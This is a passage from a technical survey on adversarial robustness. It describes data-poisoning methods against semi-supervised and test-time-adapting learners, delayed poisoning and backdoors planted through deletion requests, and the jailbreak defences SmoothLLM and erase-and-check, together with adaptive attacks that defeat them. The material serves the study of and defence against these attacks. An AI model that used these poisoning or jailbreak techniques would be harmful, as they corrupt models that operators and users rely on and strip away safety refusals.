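At the other extreme, Dekel and colleagues constructed an example with 40 features computed from just three underlying numbers. Before they added noise, any three features were enough to separate the classes, so an attacker could delete the other 37 without destroying the information about the label. Spreading the weight across features is the right strategy for such data, and their classifier was considerably more robust than an SVM. But each set of three surviving features may need its own rule, and no single set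 of weights can provide all of these rules. A classifier with information about which features are missing can apply the right one.

The same knowledge lets the classifier abstain, which is the best response once the evidence is gone. Suppose a scanner reports that it couldn't read the top of a digit. If the rest is a vertical line, the missing part might have contained a bar, so the digit could be a 1 or a 7 and the classifier should give no answer. If the scanner instead missed a few pixels near the bottom, the answer is the same whatever they were, so the classifier has no reason to abstain.

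An attacker who paints the bar black leaves no such warning. The altered 7 is identical to a genuine 1, so a classifier can abstain on it only by abstaining on that 1 as well. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is and how much harm an error would do. If 1s and 7s are equally common and the attacker erases the bar from one 7 in ten, 9 per cent of the pictures that look like a 1 are really 7s. A postal service might accept that error rate, but a bank reading the amounts on cheques probably wouldn't.

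Randomized ablation can abstain when the vote is close, but that doesn't help here, because every fragment of the altered 7 is also a fragment of a 1, so the vote for 1 may be unanimous. No valid certificate could have protected the original 7 against six changed pixels unless the classifier also classified the genuine 1 as a 7.

Dekel and colleagues consider a spammer who disables one feature after another. Once enough features are useless, the defender eventually has to design new ones and train a new filter. Spreading the weight across many features doesn't prevent this, but it keeps the old filter working for longer.

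## Can an attacker turn the cluster assumption against the learner?

In the last section, the attacker altered the inputs to a trained classifier. An attacker can instead poison the data from which the learner infers the clusters. Entropy minimization, graph methods, self-training and test-time adaptation are all vulnerable to this, because they let unlabelled data move the decision boundary.

Unlabelled data are an easy target because people rarely check them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, points out that the reason for using such data is their low cost, and that careful human review would remove this advantage.

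### Three points added or two removed

Suppose a line has a labelled example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. It also has unlabelled points at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and an unlabelled target at 5.5 whose true class is B. The learner repeatedly finds the unlabelled point closest to any labelled one and gives it the same label. It labels the points at 1 and 2 as A, and those at 8 and 9 as B. The target is then 3.5 from the nearest A and 2.5 from the nearest B, so the learner labels it B.

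An attacker who wants the target labelled A can add unlabelled points at 3, 4 and 5. The label A spreads from 2 to each of them in turn, and then to the target, which is 0.5 from the last one. A single point at 4 would be enough to fool this learner. With all three, no step is longer than 1, so the attack also works on a learner that copies labels only over distances of up to 1.

The attacker can instead delete the points at 8 and 9. The nearest B is then the labelled example at 10, which is 4.5 from the target. The nearest A is still 3.5 away, so the learner labels the target A.

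Neither attack changes a label or the target. A classifier that used only the two labelled examples would put its boundary at 5 and label the target B in every case. The poisoned data also look consistent with the cluster assumption. Once the points at 3, 4 and 5 are there, the target belongs to the group that starts at 0, and the learner can't determine from their positions whether an attacker added those points or class A extends that far.

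### A bridge between two pictures

Biggio and others had already used such bridges to make clustering algorithms merge two clusters. Carlini adapted the idea to image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones:

1. Choose a target picture, such as a dog, and the wrong label it should get, such as "cat".
2. Find a cat among the learner's labelled pictures.
3. Blend the two pictures as (1 − α) · cat + α · dog, for many values of α from 0 to 1.
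4. Add the blends to the unlabelled data. The last one is the target itself.

The network first learns the labelled cat. Smoothness means that similar pictures usually get similar outputs, so the network soon becomes confident that the nearest blend is also a cat. It then trains on that guess, which makes it more confident about the next blend, and so on along the chain to the dog. In one run, the network began to recognize the cat after about ten passes through the data and labelled the dog a cat after about 80.

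The spacing of the blends affects how well the attack works. Of the eleven spacings tested, the best placed blends three times as densely near the cat as near the dog. With too few blends near the dog, the label typically spread about nine tenths of the way from the cat to the dog and then stopped.

Carlini tested FixMatch, MixMatch and UDA, which all train on guessed labels. The table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded when the blends made up 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of the unlabelled data.

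| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, 67 per cent of the attacks succeeded at the lower share and 91 per cent at the higher one. On CIFAR-10, the lower share is about 50 pictures. Comparable attacks that used correctly labelled pictures to poison fully labelled data had needed about 1 per cent of the training set. The poisoned networks were as accurate as before on ordinary test pictures, so a standard test would not reveal the attack.

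Carlini made only eight attempts per setting, but one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics card. Carlini also trained 1,600 networks with half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training passes, and 51 per cent of the attacks on them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 25 per cent when the desired label was "horse" to 85 per cent for some other labels. Some pictures were also much easier to attack than others, and Carlini could not explain why.

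Pixel blends look odd, and a person who skims the data might throw them out. Carlini therefore also used an image generator to make a chain whose intermediate pictures look more natural. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts. An attacker who doesn't know any of the labelled pictures can start from an unlabelled picture of a cat instead. With the same share of the data poisoned, about half of these attacks produced the desired label, and the rest still gave the target a wrong one. In many cases the learner had assigned a blend in the middle of the chain to some third class, and that label then spread to both ends.

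### Better methods are easier to poison

In a comparison with 250 labels and 0.2 per cent poison, the attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time against the three recent methods. It rarely worked against four older ones, including virtual adversarial training, which had an accuracy of roughly 60 per cent at best. Carlini then deliberately weakened the recent methods by using a smaller network and less training, and found that the attack's success rate tracked their accuracy. The likely reason is that a better method gets more information from the unlabelled data, including any that an attacker has planted. Carlini concedes that the attack may have been unintentionally tailored to the recent methods, but considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

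Accuracy that comes from more labels doesn't have this drawback. On CIFAR-10, with 0.1 per cent poison, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the number of successful attacks, out of eight, from five to one on MixMatch and from five to two on UDA, but left it at seven on FixMatch. Vulnerability therefore seems to come from relying on unlabelled data, not from accuracy. Extra labels may also be too far from the chain to break it. On the line, a point at 7 correctly labelled B would be 1.5 from the target, while the attacker's point at 5 is 0.5 away.

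### Changing a few labels on a graph

An attacker can mislead a learner that spreads labels over a graph by changing very few of them. Liu, Si and colleagues studied label propagation in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019). This method minimizes the graph penalty of manifold regularization while holding the labelled scores fixed. Each link has the weight exp(−γ · distance²), so γ sets how fast the weights fall with distance.

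The solution is f = Ky, where y contains the given labels, 1 or −1, and the matrix K depends only on the positions of the points. An attacker who knows the positions and γ can so calculate exactly how much each label contributes to each prediction, and flip the labels that matter most. On the line, changing the label at 10 from B to A would also change the predicted labels at 9, 8 and 5.5.

With 50 labelled digits, label propagation told 1s from 7s in MNIST with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Flipping two or three labels (the paper gives both numbers) reduced this to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Flipping labels at random, or at the best-connected points, had little effect, so the damage depended on which labels were flipped. More labels made the learner harder to attack. With 1,000 of them, the same attack needed about five flips on the digits and about 30 on a collection of news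 stories.

Keeping the correct labels of the other points secret gave almost no protection, because the attacker could use the learner's predictions instead. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) describes a label attack that doesn't require knowing the inputs' features. But changing labels, unlike Carlini's attack, requires access to the part of the data that people check most carefully.

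### Strangers in the same batch

A model that adapts while in use, as with Tent, gets its unlabelled data from its users. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that one user's inputs can change the answers other users receive.

Most of these methods recompute the mean and spread of each feature channel from the current batch. Suppose a batch has 200 pictures, and 190 of them average 0 in some channel. One of those 190 has a value of 0.5, which is above average. If an attacker supplies the other ten pictures, each with a value of 20, the batch average rises to 1. The 0.5 is now below average, so the next layer receives a negative number instead of a positive one, even though nobody altered that picture.

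Wu and colleagues used gradients to design malicious images that would make a model give a chosen victim's image a specific wrong label. On corrupted ImageNet images, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of trials across six adaptation methods. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ten succeeded about a quarter of the time and 40 succeeded 83 to 93 per cent of the time. When the attack targeted all the other images at once, 20 malicious images raised Tent's error on those images from 45.5 to 75.0 per cent on ImageNet.

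The attack exploits the batch statistics much more than the cluster assumption. In most experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored the entropy step when they designed the malicious pictures, and the attack worked best on a method that only recomputes the statistics. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's current parameters and the other pictures in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) calls it overly optimistic to assume access to the parameters of a model that changes constantly, and argues that every input the attacker submits should count towards the attack's budget.

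One remedy is to mix the batch statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't change:

mean used = τ · (training mean) + (1 − τ) · (batch mean)

If the training mean in the example is 0 and τ = 0.6, the mixed mean is 0.4, so the value of 0.5 is above average again. The attacker would then need 13 such pictures instead of six to push the mean above 0.5. Starting from an adversarially trained network also helps. With both measures, 20 malicious pictures succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time on ImageNet, and accuracy on corrupted pictures did not fall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls more of the batch may still succeed.

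### Deletion on request

Few attackers can delete other people's training data, but privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation often let people withdraw their own. An attacker can therefore contribute data and later request that some of it be deleted.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, define what a correct deletion must achieve. Let A(D) be the model that a learning algorithm A produces from the data D, and let R be the procedure that deletes point i. The requirement is that

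R(D, A(D), i) has the same distribution as A(D without i)

The definition compares distributions because training often involves random choices. Ordinary deletion has to satisfy the definition only for requests that don't depend on the trained model, while robust deletion has to satisfy it even if an adversary who knows the model chooses i.

Ginart and colleagues illustrate the difference with two fast versions of k-means, an algorithm that summarizes data by k cluster centres. One version splits the data at random into parts, clusters each part and merges the results, so a deletion affects only one part and the merge. An adversary who knows the split can delete points from just one part. The deletion then isn't robust, because retraining would split the remaining points evenly at random, and they are no longer split that way.

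The other version rounds the centres to a grid, so most deletions don't change them. Its deletions are robust, but an adversary can slow them by always deleting a point that served as an initial centre, which forces the algorithm to start again. On about a million points, rounding reduced the average time per deletion from 608 seconds to about one second, and this attack would remove most of that gain.

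Even robust deletion guarantees only that the new model is what training on the remaining data would have produced, so it doesn't protect the model's answers. On the line, training without the points at 8 and 9 gives the target the wrong label.

### Poison that waits for a deletion

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas et al., 2022) describes a delayed attack. The attacker contributes poisoned data along with camouflage data that cancels its effect, and later asks the operator to delete the camouflage data.

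On the line, the poison could be the points at 3, 4 and 5, and the camouflage could be an example at 5.6, correctly labelled B. The target is only 0.1 from the camouflage, so the model labels it B and passes any test on that point. When the operator deletes the example at 5.6 as requested, the label A again spreads along the bridge, and the model labels the target A.

Di and colleagues made both kinds of picture by gradient matching. They altered each picture by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, so that its label still looked correct, and minimized

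1 − cos(angle between g₁ and g₂)

Here g₁ is the gradient from training on the altered pictures, and g₂ is the gradient from training on the target with the label the attacker wants. When the two gradients point the same way, training on the altered pictures has a similar effect to training on the target with that label. The attacker wants the wrong label for the poison and the right label for the camouflage.

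The poison and the camouflage each made up 0.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 300 images. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70 per cent of the time for four network designs and about 30 per cent of the time for two others. These rates come from ten attempts or fewer per setting. But an attacker can rehearse, and if one attempt in five works, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 90 per cent.

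The operator in these experiments retrained from scratch, so imperfect deletion can't explain the result. The networks learned from labelled pictures in the ordinary way, so the attack doesn't need the cluster assumption. If a learner also learns from unlabelled data, the attacker can hide poison there too.

*ReVeil* (2025) extends deletion-request attacks to backdoors, which make a model misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern. The attacker only needs to be able to contribute data and withdraw it, without access to the operator's model. Screening contributions may not stop every deletion-request attack. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes one that uses informative but harmless-looking samples, and none of the passive detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests found them.

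### Filtering the data

Pixel blends are easy to find because any three blends of the same two images lie on a straight line. Carlini's search for such triples took under ten minutes, but it can't detect chains made with an image generator. A second filter therefore uses changes in the model's predictions during training. Suppose the probability of "cat" for one blend is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 after four successive passes, and for the next blend it is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The second blend's predictions repeat the first's changes one pass later. An ordinary picture has many neighbours that affect it about equally, so its predictions rarely follow those of any one neighbour so closely.

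The filter measures the squared difference between one picture's changes and another's changes one pass later, then averages this over the five closest matches. In a typical run, the average was about 0.02 for clean pictures and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. Whenever the attack had worked, the filter separated the two groups perfectly. When the attack had failed, the filter still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1 per cent of the clean pictures. The filter requires training the network twice. Carlini expects future attacks to get around it, and the obvious aim for an attacker who knows how it works is to make the blends depend on more neighbours.

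A filter that misses some of the poison may achieve little. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers backdoor attacks in which the defender has found only some of the poisoned samples. Deleting those samples and retraining from scratch removed just 41 per cent of the poison's effect, because the new model learned the same trigger from the samples that remained. Potion instead modifies the trained model to suppress the trigger. It removed 94 per cent of the effect, compared with 83 per cent for an earlier method of this kind.

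### Trusted labels and certified votes

Some defences rely on a small set of data that the attacker can't alter. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), a defence against backdoors in unlabelled images, assumes that the labelled images are clean because there are few of them and people inspect them. This assumption is reasonable, but if it is wrong, even two or three bad labels can do a lot of damage, as the results for label propagation show. Clean labels alone also don't stop Carlini's attack, since FixMatch remained vulnerable with 4,000 of them.

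Carlini also considers two general defences unsuitable. Retraining a poisoned network requires a large clean dataset, which users of semi-supervised learning usually lack. Training with added noise limits how much the network can memorize about any one example, but it works only against attacks with fewer than about three to five poisoned examples. The smallest attacks in the table used about 50.

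A majority vote among classifiers can provide a guarantee against poisoning without identifying the poisoned examples. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) analyses defences that train many classifiers, each on a random selection of the data, and take the majority answer. It covers attackers who insert, delete or modify examples, and counts a deletion combined with an insertion as one modification. The reasoning is the same as for randomized ablation, with training examples in place of pixels.

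Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and each classifier is trained on a random selection of 500. If an attacker modifies 50 examples, about 60.5 per cent of the selections contain none of them, so the classifiers trained on those selections are unaffected. The attacker can therefore change at most 39.5 per cent of the votes. An answer with 90 per cent of the votes keeps at least 50.5 per cent and is safe, but one with 85 per cent might not be.

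The drawback is that each classifier learns from only 1 per cent of the data. If each learned from 1,000 examples instead, the same 50 modifications could affect about 64 per cent of the votes, and even a unanimous answer would have no guarantee.

### How much poison does a huge collection need?

Learners that train on data from the open web are the most exposed, because anyone can publish there. Carlini mentions an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that data, they would have to upload a million pictures, which the platform might well notice.

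The line suggests that the number of poisoned points could matter more than their share. The bridge at 3, 4 and 5 works just as well if the original clusters contain a million points each, because none of those points lies near the gap. A neural network, unlike this simple learner, has to encounter the blends often enough to learn from them, and they make up less of its training in a larger collection. Carlini's attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN had similar success rates at equal shares, but SVHN is about twelve times larger, so the same share meant about twelve times as many blends. The smallest share in these comparisons was 0.1 per cent, so they can't show whether 50 blends would also have been enough for SVHN.

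## Can the assumptions be stated for text and language models?

Most of the guarantees so far are for inputs with a fixed number of entries, each of which can change a little. Text has no fixed length, and a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Changing one letter can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, as in "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe". A smoothness assumption for text therefore needs its own measure of distance, and it will be wrong more often than the same assumption about small changes to pixels.

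### Counting edits

The usual choice is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The items can be characters, words or the bytes of a file. If S′ and T′ are the sequences S and T without their first items, then

d(S, T) = d(S′, T′) if the first items are equal

d(S, T) = 1 + the minimum of d(S′, T), d(S, T′) and d(S′, T′) otherwise

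and the distance to an empty sequence is the number of items in the other one.

The word-level edit distance between "the film was not good" and "the film was good" is 1. The first three words match, which leaves "not good" and "good". Deleting "not" takes 1 edit in total, whereas starting by inserting "good" takes 3 and starting by replacing "not" with "good" takes 2. Edit distance also stays small when words shift position. If a spammer adds a word at the start of a 300-word email, nearly every position holds a different word, but the edit distance is 1.

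Word-level edit distance doesn't measure meaning. "I enjoyed every minute" and "the film was good" express much the same opinion, but they share no words, so the distance between them is 4. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". A classifier that has to tell these meanings apart can't give the same answer for every sentence within one word of "He likes cat" without getting at least one wrong. Some defences avoid this by considering only attackers who replace words with listed synonyms, but then the guarantee doesn't cover even a single inserted word.

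### A Lipschitz constant for edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, carry the margin certificate over to text. Let g(S) be the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's. If every text T satisfies

|g(S) − g(T)| ≤ G · d(S, T)

then the rival can't overtake the winner within g(S)/G edits, rounded down. With a gap of 7 and G = 3, the answer is safe for two edits.

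To find G, they multiply the constants of the layers, as for images. Their network, LipsLev, turns each character into a vector, slides a filter along the text, adds up the results over all positions and computes the class scores. After the first step the text is a sequence of vectors, so they need an edit distance between such sequences. In theirs, deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the distance, and substituting one vector for another adds the length of their difference.

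Suppose no character's vector is longer than 1 and no two are more than 1.5 apart. One edit to the text then changes the first layer's output by at most 1.5. A filter ten characters wide covers each character at ten positions, so its constant is the sum of ten terms, one for each position. If each term is 0.1, the constant is 1. If the last layer can double a difference between two scores, G = 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 3.

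During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by its constant, so that G is at most 1. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an unconstrained network had 89.0 per cent accuracy, but its bound on G was about 2,850 and it yielded no certificates. Adding a penalty on G either left almost no certificates or produced a network that classified nearly every sentence the same way.

The table shows results, in per cent, for edits to single characters. When only one edit is allowed, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also compute the true robust accuracy by trying every possible edit, up to 85,686 per text for AG-News, a collection of news stories.

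| Task | Ordinary accuracy | True robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topic) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles. On the other tasks, the certificate misses between 23 and 36 points of the network's actual robustness, even though the network has only one convolutional layer. But certifying a news story takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

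These guarantees are weak. A classifier that labels every review positive is right about half the time, and no edit can change its prediction, so its certified accuracy is higher than LipsLev's on both sentiment tasks. AG-News has four equally common topics, so always predicting the same one would give a certified accuracy of 25 per cent, which is higher than LipsLev's at two edits.

### Deleting words at random

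Huang and colleagues' *RS-Del* is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each item in each copy of the text with probability q instead of adding noise.

Suppose an attacker has substituted r words. With probability q^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − q^r of the votes. If the winner has a share v, its answer is certified as long as

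v − (1 − q^r) > 1/2

Huang and colleagues prove that the same condition covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The reasoning resembles that of randomized ablation, except that deleted text leaves no gap, so texts of different lengths can become identical after deletion.

If the deletion rate q is 0.9 and the winning answer has 95 per cent of the votes, it is safe for up to five edits, because it keeps at least 54 per cent. With six edits it might keep only 48 per cent. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits at this deletion rate, so certifying more requires a higher one.

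The main test was malware detection, where the items are the bytes of a Windows program. With 99.5 per cent of the bytes deleted, the detector was still 96.5 per cent accurate, compared with 98.9 per cent for an ordinary one. The median certificate was 137 bytes, and certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91 per cent. Although 128 bytes is a tiny part of a program, 83 per cent of the matches made by a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer bytes than that. Accuracy fell further on a second collection, from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent with 99 per cent of the bytes deleted, and the median certificate was 68 bytes.

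Edit distance suits this problem better than it suits language. Attackers want the program to keep working, and many of their methods make a series of local changes, so the number of edits roughly tracks their effort. Huang and colleagues also tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. The smoothed detector resisted four of them better than the ordinary one did, even though most of these attacks went well beyond the certified distance.

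Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied the method to English text in *CERT-ED*. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, and the items were words. The last column of the table applies the formula to a unanimous vote.

| Task | Average words | Words deleted (%) | Accuracy of RoBERTa alone (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate (words) | Largest possible certificate |
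|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 | 13 |

Spam filtering loses almost no accuracy when nine in ten words are removed, and at least half the emails get the largest certificate the formula allows. IMDB film reviews are just as long, but accuracy falls most on them and their median certificate is only two words. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". If so, we should want small certificates, because a larger radius would include reviews with the opposite meaning.

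The vote does better than LipsLev on single-character edits, which both methods cover. A single-character edit alters at most two words, since removing a space merges two words into one. A certificate for changes to two words therefore covers every such edit. At least half of the AG-News stories have this certificate, against 38.8 per cent certified by LipsLev. The vote is also far more accurate on unedited text. But it needs 5,000 runs of the model for each text, and each certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being false.

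A fixed deletion rate leaves some of the redundancy in long texts unused. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with length. If the lowest rate is 90 per cent and the average text has 230 words, the method keeps about 23 words of any longer text, so it deletes 97.7 per cent of a 1,000-word one. An attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate, and the proof has to account for this. On four tasks, the mean certified radius rose by over 50 per cent on average, and accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

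### Why attention has no finite constant

LipsLev uses convolutions, whereas nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention layer gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights come from the dot products between the token's own vector and the others.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Their proof starts with the case where each token is a single number. Token i's output is then an average of all the tokens, in which token j has a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). Suppose the tokens are 0, 100 and −100. The first token's products are all zero, so the three weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.1, its products become 0.01, 10 and −10. Nearly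 all the weight goes to the second token, and the output jumps to almost 100.

At zero, the slope equals one third plus the variance of the tokens. It is 1 if the other two tokens are 1 and −1, 67 if they are 10 and −10, and 6,667 if they are 100 and −100. Since tokens can be as far apart as we like, the slope has no upper limit.

The Lipschitz constant of dot-product self-attention is finite for inputs of limited size, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, which gives a finite constant for all inputs if the same weight matrix produces both vectors being compared. Their bound for Euclidean distance still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens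 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 23 in each layer. Over ten layers, the product of the layer bounds would grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹³, and the certified radius would shrink accordingly.

Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, is also a problem because it magnifies differences without limit as the spread of the vector's entries approaches zero. Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, a transformer that replaces every non-Lipschitz component with a Lipschitz version, but they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that a certificate for character edits would also need a bound on how much one edit can change the output of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Voting avoids these problems because it treats the model as a black box.

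### Protecting a chat model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. The defender now has to protect the refusal, and the attacker can write any prompt.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents SmoothLLM, which votes over altered copies of a prompt:

1. Make several copies and randomly change some of the characters in each, for example 10 per cent.
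2. Let the model answer every copy, and judge whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
3. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

Many automated jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a request. The guarantee assumes that this string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. One can then calculate the chance that an altered copy of the request defeats the attack from the string's length, the share of characters altered and k. If this chance is 80 per cent, a majority vote over five copies defeats the attack 94 per cent of the time, but if it is 40 per cent, the vote succeeds only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

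The original 2023 SmoothLLM paper reported that attacks of this kind succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on several models. But SmoothLLM's theorem holds only for fragile attacks, whereas the theorem for Gaussian noise holds against every perturbation within its radius. The assumption of fragility fits harmful requests in ordinary language poorly, because they are usually still understandable after a few typing errors.

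Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no such assumption. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each version with between 1 and d tokens removed from the end. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt. If the filter recognizes a harmful request, an attacker can't hide that request by appending up to d tokens, because one of the versions checked is the original request. With d = 20, the method detected over 90 per cent of harmful prompts with this guarantee and let through over 90 per cent of harmless ones.

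The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. Covering 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks, while covering three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent chance of 1 per cent, 21 checks would reject 19 per cent of harmless prompts, though in practice the versions are alike and the errors overlap. The guarantee doesn't apply to requests worded so that the filter misses them even without added tokens.

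Latent adversarial training applies the smoothness assumption to the vectors in a model's hidden layer instead of to the text. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests even under the perturbation, up to a length limit, that makes the model most likely to comply. Because hidden vectors are continuous, training can find these perturbations with gradient steps instead of searching through strings of tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that the method resisted jailbreaks better than a strong defence trained on adversarial prompts, with far less computation. It doesn't guarantee robustness, even to small perturbations.

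### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates in papers on such defences were measured using attacks designed without the defence in mind. In 2024, Li and colleagues asked people to get round several defences, including latent adversarial training, in multi-turn conversations. These people succeeded for over 70 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, while automated attacks with a single prompt had succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

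*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting its attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One of the 12 defences, circuit breakers, trains the model so that the hidden vectors that represent harmful text move away from their original positions.

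Athalye and colleagues found the same for image defences in 2018, but language models add a difficulty. An attacker on an image classifier usually has to stay within a set distance of the original image, so a defender can at least try to cover every input in that range. A person who rewords a request or spreads it over a conversation isn't near any particular prompt. None of the certificates in this section covers these attacks, though the attacks don't make any of them false.

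### Do meanings form clusters?

A distance based on meaning would solve much of this. A model's internal vectors seem a natural source for one, but they are unreliable for single words. Models learn word vectors from context, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close. Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) had to use a list of known antonym pairs to push their vectors apart.

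Larger units of text seem to separate into clusters better. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in 13 open chat models, a single direction in the hidden vectors largely controls whether the model refuses. They computed it as the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. The two kinds of request therefore form distinguishable groups, which is what the cluster assumption needs. But the averaging networks of Frei and colleagues also separated their clusters well and were still fragile, because they merged many clusters into one direction. A model that uses the same direction to refuse requests about fraud and violence might have the same weakness. This is only an analogy, because no proof covers transformers.

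There is good evidence that smoothness around word vectors improves ordinary accuracy. In 2016, Miyato and colleagues applied virtual adversarial training to word vectors and reduced the error on IMDB reviews from about 7.3 to 5.9 per cent. Random perturbations of the same size barely reduced it.

Turning this smoothness into a guarantee about real edits is harder. A small ball around a text's vectors usually contains no other text, because changing even one word moves a vector a long way. *CERT-ED* reports that the edit certificates of one method that works partly with word vectors shrink to zero for any text longer than two words. A larger region can contain too many texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider a box with a separate range for each entry of each vector. The smallest such box that contains every version of a sentence with one word replaced by any other must allow every word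 at every position, since the replaced word could be anywhere, so it contains all sentences of that length.
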